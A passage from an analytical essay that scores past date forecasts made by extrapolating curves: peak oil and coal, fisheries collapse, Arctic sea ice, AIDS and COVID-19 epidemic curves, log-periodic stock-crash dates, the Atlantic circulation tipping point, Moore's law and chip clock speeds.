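| Hubbert, 1969 | 1,350 or 2,100 | 1990 or 2000 |
| Hubbert, 1977 | 2,000 | 1996 |
| Petroconsultants, 1995 | 1,800 | about 2005 |
| L. F. Ivanhoe, 1996 | about 2,000 | about 2010 |
| International Energy Agency, 1998 | 2,300 | 2014 |
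| Kenneth Deffeyes, 2005 | read from the straight-line plot | 2005 |

Most of these forecasts cover only conventional oil, which flows from ordinary wells, and exclude sources such as tar sands. Total oil production in 2018 was well above the 80 million barrels a day that Cavallo gives for 2004, so every predicted peak date up to 2005 was wrong for oil as a whole.

Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère wrote the 1995 report for Petroconsultants, a firm that kept a large database of oil fields. They corrected the reported reserves country by country and added estimates of undiscovered oil. For most countries that had not yet peaked, they assumed that production would start to fall once half the total had been extracted. They summarized their findings in "The End of Cheap Oil", published in *Scientific American* in March 1998. According to Deming, they predicted a peak shortly after 2000 and an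 irreversible decline. Their data were much better than Hubbert's, and they thought this made their work more reliable than the warnings of the 1970s. Oil & Gas Journal's *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment* disputed that at the time and criticized the methods as opaque and the results as inconclusive.

Deffeyes, a geologist, applied the straight-line plot to world oil production. In 2001 he expected a peak within the decade, and he later settled on Thanksgiving 2005. He meant the year as a forecast, but the day is hard to take seriously because nobody could measure world production that precisely.

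Sorrell and Speirs report that estimates of total recoverable oil had been rising for fifty years, with little sign of stopping, and that those current in 2009 ranged from 2,000 billion to 4,300 billion barrels. This growth explains less of the error in the dates than one might expect. Sorrell and Speirs calculate that, in a simple logistic model of world production, another billion barrels delays the peak by only 4.7 days. At that rate, an extra trillion barrels, almost as much as Hubbert's 1956 total, would delay it by about 13 years.

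Demand also made a large difference. In the mid-1950s world oil production was doubling every ten years, and a curve that continues such growth quickly uses up any assumed total of recoverable oil. After the price shocks of the 1970s, consumption grew much more slowly. Bentley and Boyle blame this slowdown for the failure of Hubbert's 1996 date and of a BP forecast that production outside the communist countries would peak in about 1985. Their explanation is convincing, but it means a forecaster needs to predict demand as well as geology to get the date right.

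Bentley and Boyle considered forecasts of a peak before 2020 the most realistic and were scathing about organizations that expected none. Those organizations were closer to the truth about the direction of production, though several overestimated its growth. Their forecasts for 2020 ranged from 90 million to 114 million barrels a day.

Sorrell and Speirs's own range for the peak in conventional oil ran from 2009 to 2031. They thought a peak after 2030 would require optimistic assumptions about the total amount of recoverable oil, as well as either slower growth in demand or a steep decline after the peak.

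### Did the shale boom refute Hubbert?

Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, argues that Hubbert's forecast failed. US production in 2019 was more than 13 times what Hubbert's main curve gave for that year, and the country has extracted more than the largest total he considered. Deming also thinks the method was unsound from the start, because Hubbert had acknowledged since the 1940s that a production curve could have several peaks and so had no grounds for assuming that the first would be the last. Ohio, which Hubbert used as an example of a region past its peak, exceeded its 1890s production record in 2019.

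At a symposium in 1980, Hubbert said that small regions have irregular production curves, but that in an area as large as the United States the irregularities tend to cancel out, leaving one main peak. They do when they are unrelated, as when a new field opens in one state while another state's fields run down. But when a new technique spreads to many regions within a few years, their production rises together and the national curve gets a new peak.

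Defenders of the theory say that it concerned conventional oil and the technology of the time. Hubbert's writings and statements provide good evidence for this. The 1956 reserve figures cover oil that producers could extract with existing methods, and in 1980 he explicitly excluded oil shale, coal and the heavy oil of Venezuela's Orinoco region. On this reading, he correctly forecast the course of conventional production, and shale is a separate resource with its own curve. The abstract of *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* calls his forecasts prescient.

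The defence has some force, since Hubbert did foresee a decline that lasted nearly four decades. But "oil shale" in 1980 meant rock that has to be heated to yield oil. The recent boom comes mostly from ordinary crude trapped in dense rock, which official statistics count as crude oil. Hubbert also considered better technology in 1956 and said that it would mainly slow the decline. And his main estimate of the total was too low even for the older kind of production. By 2008 the country had extracted 198 billion barrels, only about 16 billion of them from Alaska. Like Pearl and Reed's clause about "serious or cataclysmic alteration", a condition that technology stays the same makes the forecast harder to refute but much less useful.

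Hubbert's critics were right that his estimates of total US oil were too low, but mostly wrong about when production would peak. In 1957 Richard Gonzalez correctly predicted that estimates of 150 billion to 200 billion barrels would prove conservative as techniques improved. But many of the rival estimates were far higher. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists US Geological Survey figures from the 1960s of 590 billion barrels and more. In Cavallo's version of the logistic model, a total of only 350 billion barrels delays the peak to 1982. Anyone who put the Survey's figures into the curve would have predicted a peak well over a decade after the actual one in 1970.

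Deming goes too far when he says that a single curve had little or no predictive value. For a company planning pipelines in 1956, Hubbert's curve was a better guide to the next thirty years than the optimists' totals. Cavallo attributes this to stable markets, a reasonable estimate of the easily extractable oil, and cheap imports that could fill the gap when US production stopped growing. Demand was also rising by 4% to 5% a year, so the peak was close and there was little time for new technology or politics to upset the forecast. These conditions don't hold for a forecast fifty years ahead, and Hubbert's date for the world peak was much less accurate.

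### Coal, and peaks that come from falling demand

Hubbert's coal forecasts cannot be judged yet. He put the world peak at about 2150, assuming 2,500 billion tonnes of recoverable coal and maximum production three times that of 1956. He stressed that a higher maximum would make the peak come earlier.

Later forecasters fitted curves to coal production itself and got much earlier dates. In 2010 Tadeusz Patzek and Gregory Croft summed several bell curves and concluded that production from existing coalfields would peak in about 2011. World production was then a little under 8 billion tonnes a year, and it has since risen to more than 9 billion. In 2011 David Rutledge estimated that the world would mine 680 billion tonnes in total, about a quarter of Hubbert's figure, and 90% of it by 2070. It is too early to check that date, but production would have to average less than half its present level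 from now on to stay within his estimated total.

Hubbert expected US coal production to grow until about 2150 and reach four times its 1956 level. It peaked in 2008 at about 1.2 billion short tons and fell to 533 million in 2025. The country has mined only about a tenth of the 950 billion short tons in Hubbert's estimate. Production fell because power companies switched to cheap gas, and later to wind and solar power.

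A peak caused by falling demand can look exactly like depletion on a graph. Deming cites a 1998 study by the geologist Peter McCabe of anthracite, a hard coal, in Pennsylvania. Production closely followed a symmetrical Hubbert curve, but it fell because people stopped buying anthracite, and plenty remains. The area under such a curve shows how much coal customers wanted, and a forecaster who took it for the amount in the ground would badly underestimate the supply.

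The depletion theory holds that production falls because the easy half of the resource is gone and the rest comes out too slowly to make up for it. If so, producers should be pumping as fast as they can while buyers bid up the price. If production is falling because demand is, prices should be weak and producers should have capacity to spare. A peak on the predicted date therefore supports the theory only if prices are high and producers have no spare capacity. If electric cars caused world oil production to peak in 2030, the peak would fall within Sorrell and Speirs's range, but it would not be evidence that half the oil was gone.

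## Did fisheries, sea ice, epidemics and markets turn on the fitted dates?

Dates for peak oil take decades to check, but sea ice, epidemics and share prices change faster, so most of the dates forecast for them have already passed. Some forecasts came close, mainly those for the first peak of an epidemic or the end of a market boom. Forecasts that something would disappear completely, such as summer sea ice or deaths from a disease, were much less accurate.

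### Fisheries: the year 2048

In November 2006 the marine biologist Boris Worm and an international team published a paper in *Science* on how the loss of ocean species harms people. The press focused on its projection that all the fish and seafood species people then caught would collapse by 2048.

The data were yearly catches since 1950. Worm's team counted a species as collapsed if its catch was below 10% of the highest on record, and by that measure 29% had collapsed by 2003. They fitted a power curve, in which the collapsed share rises as a fixed power of the time elapsed, and extended it to 100%. If the share started at zero in 1950, reached 29% in 2003 and grew with the square of the time elapsed, it would reach 99% in 2048, which almost reproduces their date. A straight line through the same two points doesn't reach 100% until 2133. Collapses had been speeding up, which was a reason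 to prefer the curve, but the data couldn't show that they would keep speeding up for another 45 years. The team gave a single year, without a range.

Mongabay's *All stocks of wild seafood species to collapse by 2048* (2006) quotes Worm as saying that the species would collapse within his lifetime "if the long-term trend continues".

Fisheries scientists objected mostly to the data. *Biodiversity Loss in the Ocean* (2007), a letter in *Science*, called the projection inaccurate and too pessimistic because catches are rarely a good measure of how many fish there are. When a government cuts quotas to let a stock recover, the stock can count as collapsed while its numbers are growing. Michael Wilberg and Thomas Miller added that the definition of collapse could produce a rising trend in collapses. A species counted as collapsed when its catch fell below 10% of its record, which can happen only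 after the record is set, and a longer series gives more species time to set an unusually high one. Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, called the paper "just mind-boggling stupid", as quoted in Deckboss' *A new cooperation of fisheries scientists* (2009).

The two opponents, Worm and Hilborn, then spent two years reassessing the evidence with 19 co-authors, using estimates of fish abundance as well as catches (Pacific Standard, *Can This Fishery Be Saved?*, 2009). In *Rebuilding Global Fisheries* (2009), Worm, Hilborn and colleagues reported that fishing pressure had recently fallen in five of ten well-studied ecosystems, and that in seven it was at or below the level that should give the largest sustainable catch. But 63% of assessed stocks worldwide still needed rebuilding. The press release, *New hope for fisheries* (2009), presented the results as evidence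 that measures against overfishing were starting to work.

The joint paper didn't replace 2048 with another year. Its ten ecosystems may not be typical, since scientists tend to study the fisheries that governments manage, but it showed within three years that the condition behind the date was not holding in several major regions. In 2025 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization classed about 35% of the world's assessed stocks as overfished, a much milder state than collapse. It is too early to score the 2048 date, but a total collapse by then looks very unlikely.

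### Sea ice: 2013 to 2016

Arctic sea ice shrinks every summer to a minimum in September. Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres remain.

In September 2007 Arctic sea ice shrank to a minimum far below the previous record. That December Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, presented a projection that summer ice could be gone by 2013. Al Gore mentioned the work in his Nobel Peace Prize speech, warning that the ice could disappear in "as little as 7 years". The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2025) explains in *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!* that Maslowski ran one of the most detailed ice models of the time. He got the date by extending a straight line through the ice volumes the model had calculated for past years, rather than by running the model into the future.

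Maslowski and colleagues published a later version in *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice* (2012). They extended the 1996–2007 trend from an ice volume of just under 9,000 cubic kilometres in autumn 2007, which gave a nearly ice-free summer in 2016 ± 3 years. They also calculated trends for other periods, and the table shows the date each would give from the same starting point.

| Period fitted | Trend, cubic km per year | Volume reaches zero |
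|---|---|---|
| 1979–1996 | +109 | never |
| 1979–2004 | −343 | 2034 |
| 1996–2004 | −1,636 | 2013 |
| 1996–2007 | −1,120 | 2016 |

The date depends almost entirely on the choice of period. Maslowski's team started in 1996 because the decline had become much steeper in the mid-1990s, which is reasonable if the steeper decline was going to last. Their margin of three years was too narrow even by their own figures. They gave the trend a standard deviation of 2,353 cubic kilometres a year, more than twice the trend, so ice growth was within one standard deviation of their estimate. They acknowledged the high uncertainty and called the date a lower bound on when summer ice might vanish.

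Newspapers dropped that qualification. The *Guardian* reported 2016 as a US Navy prediction from a new computer model, but Maslowski said it was neither (Pidcock 2013, *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time?*). He explained that his team had extended past trends, assuming the processes behind the ice loss would stay the same.

Peter Wadhams, a sea ice researcher at Cambridge University, was more committed to his date, predicting that the summer ice would collapse in 2015–16. Carbon Brief's *Arguing over when the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free* infers that he was extrapolating ice volumes from PIOMAS, a University of Washington model that reconstructs past ice from observations. Schmidt reproduces a graph of the kind Wadhams showed, in which an exponential curve reaches zero in 2015. At a Royal Society workshop in 2014, Schmidt asked Wadhams whether the extrapolation had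 any physical basis, and Wadhams said it did not.

In June 2015 Wadhams also predicted an ice extent of 0.98 million square kilometres for that September. The actual extent was 4.6 million, according to Climate Home News (2016). The next year he said that the central Arctic would be free of summer ice in 2017 or 2018. Vic Socotra's *Tacitus Speaks* quotes a *Telegraph* interview in which Wadhams admitted that the decline had been slower than he predicted, but still expected very little ice within "a very small number of years".

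The ice has never come close to the threshold. The lowest September average was 3.6 million square kilometres, in 2012. The 2026 minimum was 4.60 million, tied with those of 2008, 2010 and 2025, according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). The date error for the 2016 forecast is therefore at least +10 years, and the forecast's range ended in 2019. The twenty lowest minima on record are those of the past twenty years, so the forecasters were right that the ice had entered a new state, but it has hardly declined during those years.

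Most experts rejected these dates at the time, as the climate scientist Ed Hawkins points out in Science Feedback's *Sensational headline contradicts article message*. In April 2012 Schweiger, Lindsay and Bitz of the University of Washington explained what was wrong with extrapolating the PIOMAS data. A straight line or an exponential curve leaves out an effect that slows the loss as the ice thins, and winds pile up unusually persistent ice north of Greenland. They thought an S-shaped curve made more sense.

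An S-shaped curve didn't make the method reliable, though. Schweiger and his co-authors took several runs of one climate model that differed only in their natural fluctuations, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the years 1979–2011 in each. The extrapolated curves diverged enormously because fluctuations lasting decades had bent them, which couldn't be detected from the quality of the fit. Schweiger and his co-authors concluded that natural variability might make extrapolation hopeless, and preferred the climate models' range of 2040 to 2100.

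Later observations support them. In *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, England, Polvani and colleagues (2025) found no statistically significant decline in September ice since 2005. The trend for 2005–2024 was four to five times weaker than the steepest twenty-year trend, that of 1993–2012. Climate models give a pause like this a probability of nearly 20%, and about half of the simulated pauses last another five years. They think natural fluctuations have recently offset much of the loss from warming, and cite several studies in which such fluctuations had made the earlier decline steeper.

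A straight line fitted to the past twenty years of sea ice data would now give an ice-free date in the 2120s, which is no more trustworthy than the date of 2016. Winter ice has already started falling again. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Record-Low Arctic Winter Sea Ice in 2025 and 2026 Signals Continued Decline* (2026) reports record lows in both years.

Maslowski had good reason to distrust the climate models of 2007, because their average decline in September ice lagged the observed decline by about thirty years. But he was wrong to rely on a short trend instead. In *When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?*, Overland and Wang (2013) compared three ways of predicting the date. Extrapolating ice volume gave 2020 or earlier, the only one of the three predictions that has failed so far. Assuming a few more sudden losses like those of 2007 and 2012 gave 2030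 ± 10 years, and climate models gave 2040 or later.

### AIDS and Farr's law

Epidemics seem better suited to curve-fitting, because most rise and then fall. In 1840 the English statistician William Farr noticed that deaths in a smallpox epidemic followed a roughly symmetrical curve. His method, now called Farr's law, uses the ratios between successive counts. Suppose an epidemic causes 100 cases in its first year, 200 in the second and 320 in the third. Cases grew by a factor of 2 and then by a factor of 1.6, so the growth factor shrank by a fifth. If it keeps shrinking by a fifth each year, the next factors are 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82. Cases then peak at about 420 in the fifth year and fall to 344 in the sixth. Whenever the growth factor shrinks by a constant proportion, cases follow the bell-shaped normal curve.

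Farr used the method in 1866, when cattle plague was spreading fast in Britain. He wrote to a newspaper that the outbreak would soon peak and subside, and it did. But Parliament had just ordered the slaughter of infected cattle, so it is hard to know how much of the forecast's success was due to the curve.

In 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied Farr's law to AIDS in the United States. They fitted a normal curve to the cases reported for 1982 to 1987, and it matched them closely. Extended past 1987, the curve peaked in late 1988 and fell to a low point by the mid-1990s, with a total of around 200,000 cases.

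The total number of AIDS cases passed 200,000 by the end of 1991 and 500,000 in 1995, and reached about 774,000 by the end of 2000. New cases peaked around 1993, so the forecast date was off by four or five years. Health officials widened the definition of AIDS in 1993, which raised later counts, but the total had already passed the forecast by then.

Bregman and Langmuir's curve was closer to the course of HIV infections, which peaked in the mid-1980s. Without treatment, AIDS takes about ten years to develop, so by 1988 hundreds of thousands of people already carried the virus and would fall ill in the 1990s. Six years of AIDS counts contained little information about them, and a symmetrical curve could not represent the delay. It also could not represent the effect of new drug combinations, which kept infected people from developing AIDS and brought a steep decline in cases after 1995.

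### The COVID-19 fits of early 2020

Thirty years later, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington used a similar curve for COVID-19. Its first model assumed that daily deaths in each US state would follow a normal curve. American data covered only the beginning of the wave, so IHME used data from Wuhan, where the first wave was already over, to estimate the time from restrictions to the peak in deaths.

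On 26 March 2020 IHME forecast about 81,000 US deaths from Covid-19 over the next four months, with fewer than ten a day by early June. The White House cited its forecasts, and hospitals planned around them. The table compares successive forecasts of total deaths by about the start of August.

| Published in 2020 | Forecast deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 |
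| 8 April | 60,415 | 31,221–126,703 |
| 4 May, new model | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 |
| Actual | about 155,000 | |

The April forecast used more data than the March one and had a narrower range, but it was further from the actual total, which the March range just included. The ranges were even less reliable for short-term forecasts. Roman Marchant and colleagues found that the next day's deaths in a state fell outside IHME's 95% range up to 70% of the time.

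IHME predicted the first peak well, expecting daily deaths to peak in mid-April, about a week before the weekly average did. It predicted the decline less well. A normal curve falls as fast as it rises, but American restrictions were looser than Wuhan's and deaths came down slowly. Several hundred people a day were still dying in early June. Daily deaths later passed the April peak, exceeding 3,000 in January 2021.

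On 4 May, IHME added a model of person-to-person spread to its method, and its forecast nearly doubled from the roughly 72,000 deaths it had given in late April. Unlike the normal curve, the new model could represent a second wave if people relaxed their precautions. Dates are still hard to forecast with a transmission model, because small differences in early data can move the turning point a long way.

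### Log-periodic crash dates

Didier Sornette's group is best known for dating the end of financial bubbles, though he and Johansen also used a version of the method for their 2052 population date. The idea is that investors in a bubble copy one another. Rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up faster, until the growth can't continue. The group fits this formula to the logarithm of the price p:

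ln p(t) = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m · cos(ω ln(T − t) − φ)

T is the critical time, B is negative, and m lies between 0 and 1. As t approaches T, the last two terms shrink to zero, so the price approaches a finite value while its growth rate goes to infinity. The cosine adds waves that get shorter toward T, which is why the method is called log-periodic. C sets their size, φ their position and ω how quickly they shorten. If ω is 9.06, each wave lasts half as long as the one before, so peaks might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before T.

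In theory the waves help to determine the date, because a forecaster can estimate when the shortening gaps between them will reach zero. But the formula has seven constants, and many combinations fit about equally well. The group therefore repeats the fit over different periods and reports the spread of critical times. T is only the most likely date for the bubble to end, and the theory allows the bubble to end earlier or without a crash.

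In July 2009, Sornette's group announced that the Shanghai stock market was in a bubble and would most likely crash between 17 and 27 July. The market peaked on 4 August, eight days after that range ended, and then fell by more than 20% in four weeks. The range covered only the middle 60% of the fitted dates. The group counts this forecast as a success, along with its forecasts of the 2006 peak in US house prices and the 2008 peak in oil prices.

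It also had clear failures. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou fitted a related curve to the falling S&P 500 index of US shares. They expected a temporary recovery, then a further decline into the first half of 2004. Instead, the index began a long rise in March 2003 and gained about 40% in a year.

Judging the method requires a record of its misses as well as its successes. Sornette's group acknowledged this problem and launched the Financial Bubble Experiment in November 2009 to address it. The researchers first published only a digital fingerprint of their forecast file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and released the file itself about six months later. The delay kept the forecasts from influencing the market, and the fingerprint proved that nobody had rewritten them. The first round covered four assets, the second seven and the third 27, and the group gave dates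 for most of the assets.

Gold, one of the first four assets, is the experiment's best-known success. The price peaked above $1,200 an ounce in early December 2009 and fell by more than 10% over the next two months. But it was back at a record by May 2010 and reached about $1,900 in September 2011. A trader who sold at the December peak and bought back in February would have made money, but one who took the forecast to mean that the boom was over would have missed the later rise. Cotton, another of the four, rose to a record of more than $2 a pound in 2011.

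Sealing the forecasts rules out hindsight, but what counts as a hit is still unclear. The group predicts a "change of regime", which can mean a crash, a brief correction or just slower growth. Volatile prices often fall 10% within a few months, so the hit rate means little without a comparison, such as the hit rate of randomly chosen dates.

An outside test had mixed results. David Brée and Nathan Joseph fitted the formula to the periods before 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven of the fits had constants in the ranges that Johansen and Sornette regarded as characteristic of a bubble. But they found that the method could have predicted the index's fall in the global financial crisis. The formula probably captures a real feature of overheated markets, but there is little evidence that it can predict when the overheating will end.

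### The Atlantic circulation: 2057?

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. A collapse would cool northern Europe severely and shift tropical rains. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen estimated that the AMOC would reach a tipping point in about 2057 if greenhouse gas emissions continued as before, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

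Direct measurements of the whole circulation at one latitude only began in 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. Their method uses changes in how the temperatures fluctuate, rather than extrapolating the temperatures themselves. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations get larger and each month's value resembles the previous month's more closely. Researchers can estimate the recovery rate, α, from these two changes.

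In the simplest model of a tipping point, α² is proportional to the distance from it. The Ditlevsens assumed that the AMOC was stable until 1924 and then moved towards the tipping point at a steady speed. If so, α² falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the tipping date.

Small errors in the recovery rate, α, greatly change the predicted date. If the rate falls by 30% in a century, its square falls by about half, and at that pace it reaches zero, the tipping point, in roughly another century. If the rate really fell by 20%, the remaining time is 178 years, and if it fell by 40%, only 56 years.

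Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science Advances* that the uncertainties are too large to predict a tipping date in this way, even if a tipping point is approaching. One reason is that extending the straight line assumes that the simple model is right and that the climate will keep pushing the AMOC at the same speed. Another is that temperatures in one patch of ocean also respond to other influences, such as the atmosphere. The researchers also questioned the data, because ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century and the gaps were filled by statistical methods. Both the sparse measurements and the gap-filling affect the size and persistence of the fluctuations, which the method measures.

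They then repeated the calculation with different temperature datasets and different ways of isolating the AMOC's influence. The tipping dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. The earlier range of 2025 to 2095 allowed for parameter error within one model and one version of the data, but the choice of data alone could move the date by thousands of years. This removes most of the reason to believe the earlier range, though it doesn't make an early collapse any less likely.

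Later work has not settled when, or whether, the AMOC will collapse. In 2024 Emma Smolders, René van Westen and Henk Dijkstra used South Atlantic salinity instead of temperature and estimated a collapse between 2037 and 2064. They also extrapolated from past data, so their estimate is open to some of the same objections. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) tested 34 climate models under extreme warming or large inflows of fresh water. The AMOC weakened in all of them but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) looked at models that run past 2100 and found that the northern part of the AMOC shut down in every high-emissions simulation, usually in the century after 2100.

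Baker's and Drijfhout's results conflict less than they seem to, because a weak, wind-driven circulation can persist after the northern part has shut down. Drijfhout's team counts this as a shutdown, but it doesn't meet Baker's definition of a collapse. Anyone scoring the 2057 date will first have to choose between these definitions.

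## How well do Moore's law and other technology trends predict dates?

Technology trends have a better record than most of the curves discussed so far. Moore's law, under which the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two, has lasted in some form for sixty years, though Moore had to change the doubling time after ten. People often cite it as proof that extrapolation works, but the closely related trend in chip speed broke a few years after the industry used it to forecast dates.

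### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965, *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, what would happen to his industry over the next ten years. The most complex circuits had grown from one component in 1959 to 50 or 60, nearly doubling every year. Moore drew his line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he extended it to 1975 and projected 65,000 components on a single chip. He later said he had "blindly extrapolated" the trend (Los Angeles Times, *Silicon Valley's foundation stone*, 2015).

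The most complex chip of 1975 was a 16-kilobit memory with about 32,000 components, so the count had doubled nine times since 1965 instead of the ten times Moore predicted. Moore's line passes 32,000 in 1974, a date error of +1 year. Intel's *Moore's Law* gives the 1975 count as 65,536, which would make the forecast exact, but Moore's own count is the lower one. Either way, the forecast was very good for a line based on six years of data.

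Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a rise of about 65,000-fold in the number of components per chip. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines allowed 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these account for a 640-fold increase, and the remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, such as using the empty space between components. The newest memory chips had almost no empty space left, and Moore thought better design could add at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

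The slowdown began immediately, five years earlier than Moore had predicted. He had expected the delay because he knew that Intel, which he had co-founded, was about to release larger memories built from charge-coupled devices. Then engineers found that alpha particles from the packaging were corrupting stored data. Charge-coupled devices were especially sensitive to this, and the larger memories never went on sale. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore admitted that he would have done better to trust his calculation than his inside knowledge.

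Chip area and line width alone give a doubling every 21 months and about 105 million components in 1995. The 64-megabit memory chips due that year had about 134 million, counting two per bit as Moore did, so his calculation was off by less than a year after two decades. The forecast he published ran about three years ahead of the chips in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it was off by about a year, because its two-year doubling time was slightly too long, which made up for putting the slowdown too late. The 1965 line reaches 134 million in 1986, nine years too early. Moore's second forecast held up much longer than his first, and the main difference is that he had examined what was driving the growth and which part of it was about to run out.

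The prediction that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years has held up well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and at that rate a chip would have about 220 billion in 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced that year, has 208 billion, but it is two pieces of silicon joined together, and counting only one piece would put it about two years behind. A looser definition of a chip puts the count well ahead of the curve. Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'* mentions a 2024 chip, about the size of a dinner plate, with 4 trillion transistors.

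The law's reputation also benefits from a flexible definition. Moore joked in 1995 that it had come to mean almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on logarithmic paper. Mollick (2006) judged that the law's actual performance did not justify the praise for it, noting that Moore revised the rate after only ten years. That is a fair criticism of the "law" but a bit harsh on the forecasts, because the first covered only the ten years to 1975 and did well.

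Moore's law was also likely to be unusually steady because, unlike the trends in Arctic ice and AIDS cases, it served as a schedule that chipmakers and their suppliers tried to meet. A company that expected its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years had to plan to do the same.

### The clock-speed forecasts

A chip's clock speed is the number of basic steps it performs per second. Clock speeds rose along with transistor counts for decades, and the industry also planned for them through the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Design & Reuse reported the projected speeds from the 1999 edition, and a presentation by Kahng (2002) reproduces those from the 2001 edition. The table compares these projections with the speed of Intel's fastest desktop processor up to each date, in gigahertz (billions of steps per second).

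| Year | 1999 roadmap | 2001 roadmap | Fastest Intel desktop chip so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2002 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 2003 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2004 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 | 3.8 |

Both editions of the roadmap look accurate through 2004, and real chips were sometimes ahead of them. Then clock speeds stalled. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz processor in late 2004 and didn't beat 3.8 GHz on the desktop until late 2011. An IBM mainframe reached 5.2 GHz in 2010, five years after the date in the 2001 roadmap, and ordinary desktop chips reached that speed in about 2020. The fastest desktop processor of 2024 ran at 6.2 GHz in short bursts, so the predicted date for 6.7 GHz was at least 17 years too early.

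The newer edition had the larger error, even though its editors had two more years of data. It projected that speeds would grow by 26% a year between 2001 and 2007. By 2013 the roadmap projected growth of only 4% a year.

Heat caused the break. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it must move) times the square of the voltage times the clock speed. For decades, each generation of smaller transistors also ran at a lower voltage. Cutting the voltage by 30% halves the power, which leaves room for a faster clock. In the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. From then on, a faster clock meant a hotter chip, and the 2007 roadmap gave about 120 watts as the practical limit.

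Transistor counts kept growing after clock speeds levelled off because they depended much less on voltage. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. The two trends diverged within about two years, even though they described the same product and the same companies planned around both. Clock speeds up to 2003 gave little sign of this, although some engineers could see the heat problem coming. The divergence also shows that an industry cannot always make a forecast come true by aiming for it.

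### When was Moore's law supposed to end?

Forecasters have also given dates for the end of Moore's law, and many of the early ones were too pessimistic. In 1995 Moore said he had no idea what would happen once chips had features smaller than 0.18 microns, and saw no way for conventional optics to go further. He added that some people in the industry had said the same about one micron. Chipmakers passed 0.18 microns in about 2001 and kept using lenses and ultraviolet light to print their most advanced chips until almost 2020. The industry's own roadmap was more accurate. In a passage from the mid-1990s, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), the roadmap predicted no major physical limits for the next 15 to 20 years.

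Later dates are harder to score. In 2013 Robert Colwell, a former chief architect at Intel, said that 2020 was the earliest year in which one could call Moore's law dead, though he was open to 2022. The 2015 roadmap forecast that transistors would stop shrinking after 2021. Manufacturers have since released two more generations, called 3 and 2 nanometres, though those names no longer describe any real dimension on the chip. Density is still rising, but more slowly, and the basic memory cell hardly shrank between the 5 and 3 nanometre generations. One could reasonably say that Colwell was right if Moore's law means a doubling of density every two years, or that the law still holds if it refers to the number of transistors per product.

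Moore was more perceptive about a trend he expected to fail. The semiconductor industry's sales were about 0.1% of world output in 1986. Extending the trend gave 1% in about 2005, 10% in about 2025, and 100% by the middle of the century. Moore showed the graph to argue that growth had to slow, and said that a share much above 1% would surprise him. The share was about 0.5% in 2005 and 0.7% in 2025. Moore had no better data than anyone else, but he noticed that the trend led to an impossible result and considered how large other industries had ever become.

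### A formula for forecast errors

Moore's law is famous partly because it worked, so it can't show how well technology trends predict in general. Farmer and Lafond studied many technologies and tried to predict both their costs and the size of the forecast errors.

In their random walk model, the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by a fixed drift μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

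The shocks have a standard deviation of K. For solar modules K is 0.15, so the price typically deviates about 15% from its trend in a single year. Farmer and Lafond estimate μ as the average change over the last m years and project it forward from the latest value.

There are two sources of error in such a forecast. First, new shocks accumulate. Over τ years they add up to a variance of K²τ. Second, the estimate of μ is slightly wrong, because it is an average of only m noisy changes. Its variance is K²/m, and the mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes K²τ²/m. Adding the two gives

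expected squared error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

With five yearly changes to go on, a forecast one year ahead has a typical error of about 1.1K, and one twenty years ahead has an error of 10K. With 33 changes, the twenty-year error drops to 5.7K. The second term overtakes the first when τ is larger than m. In other words, once a forecast looks further ahead than the data look back, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the trend. (Forecasters also have to estimate K, which makes the errors somewhat larger relative to their estimate when m is small.)

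Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They started at every possible year in each cost series, used only the previous six years of data, and forecast all the later years. This gave 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for no more than twenty years ahead. The technologies ranged from transistors, whose cost fell by about 40% a year, to milk, at 2% a year.

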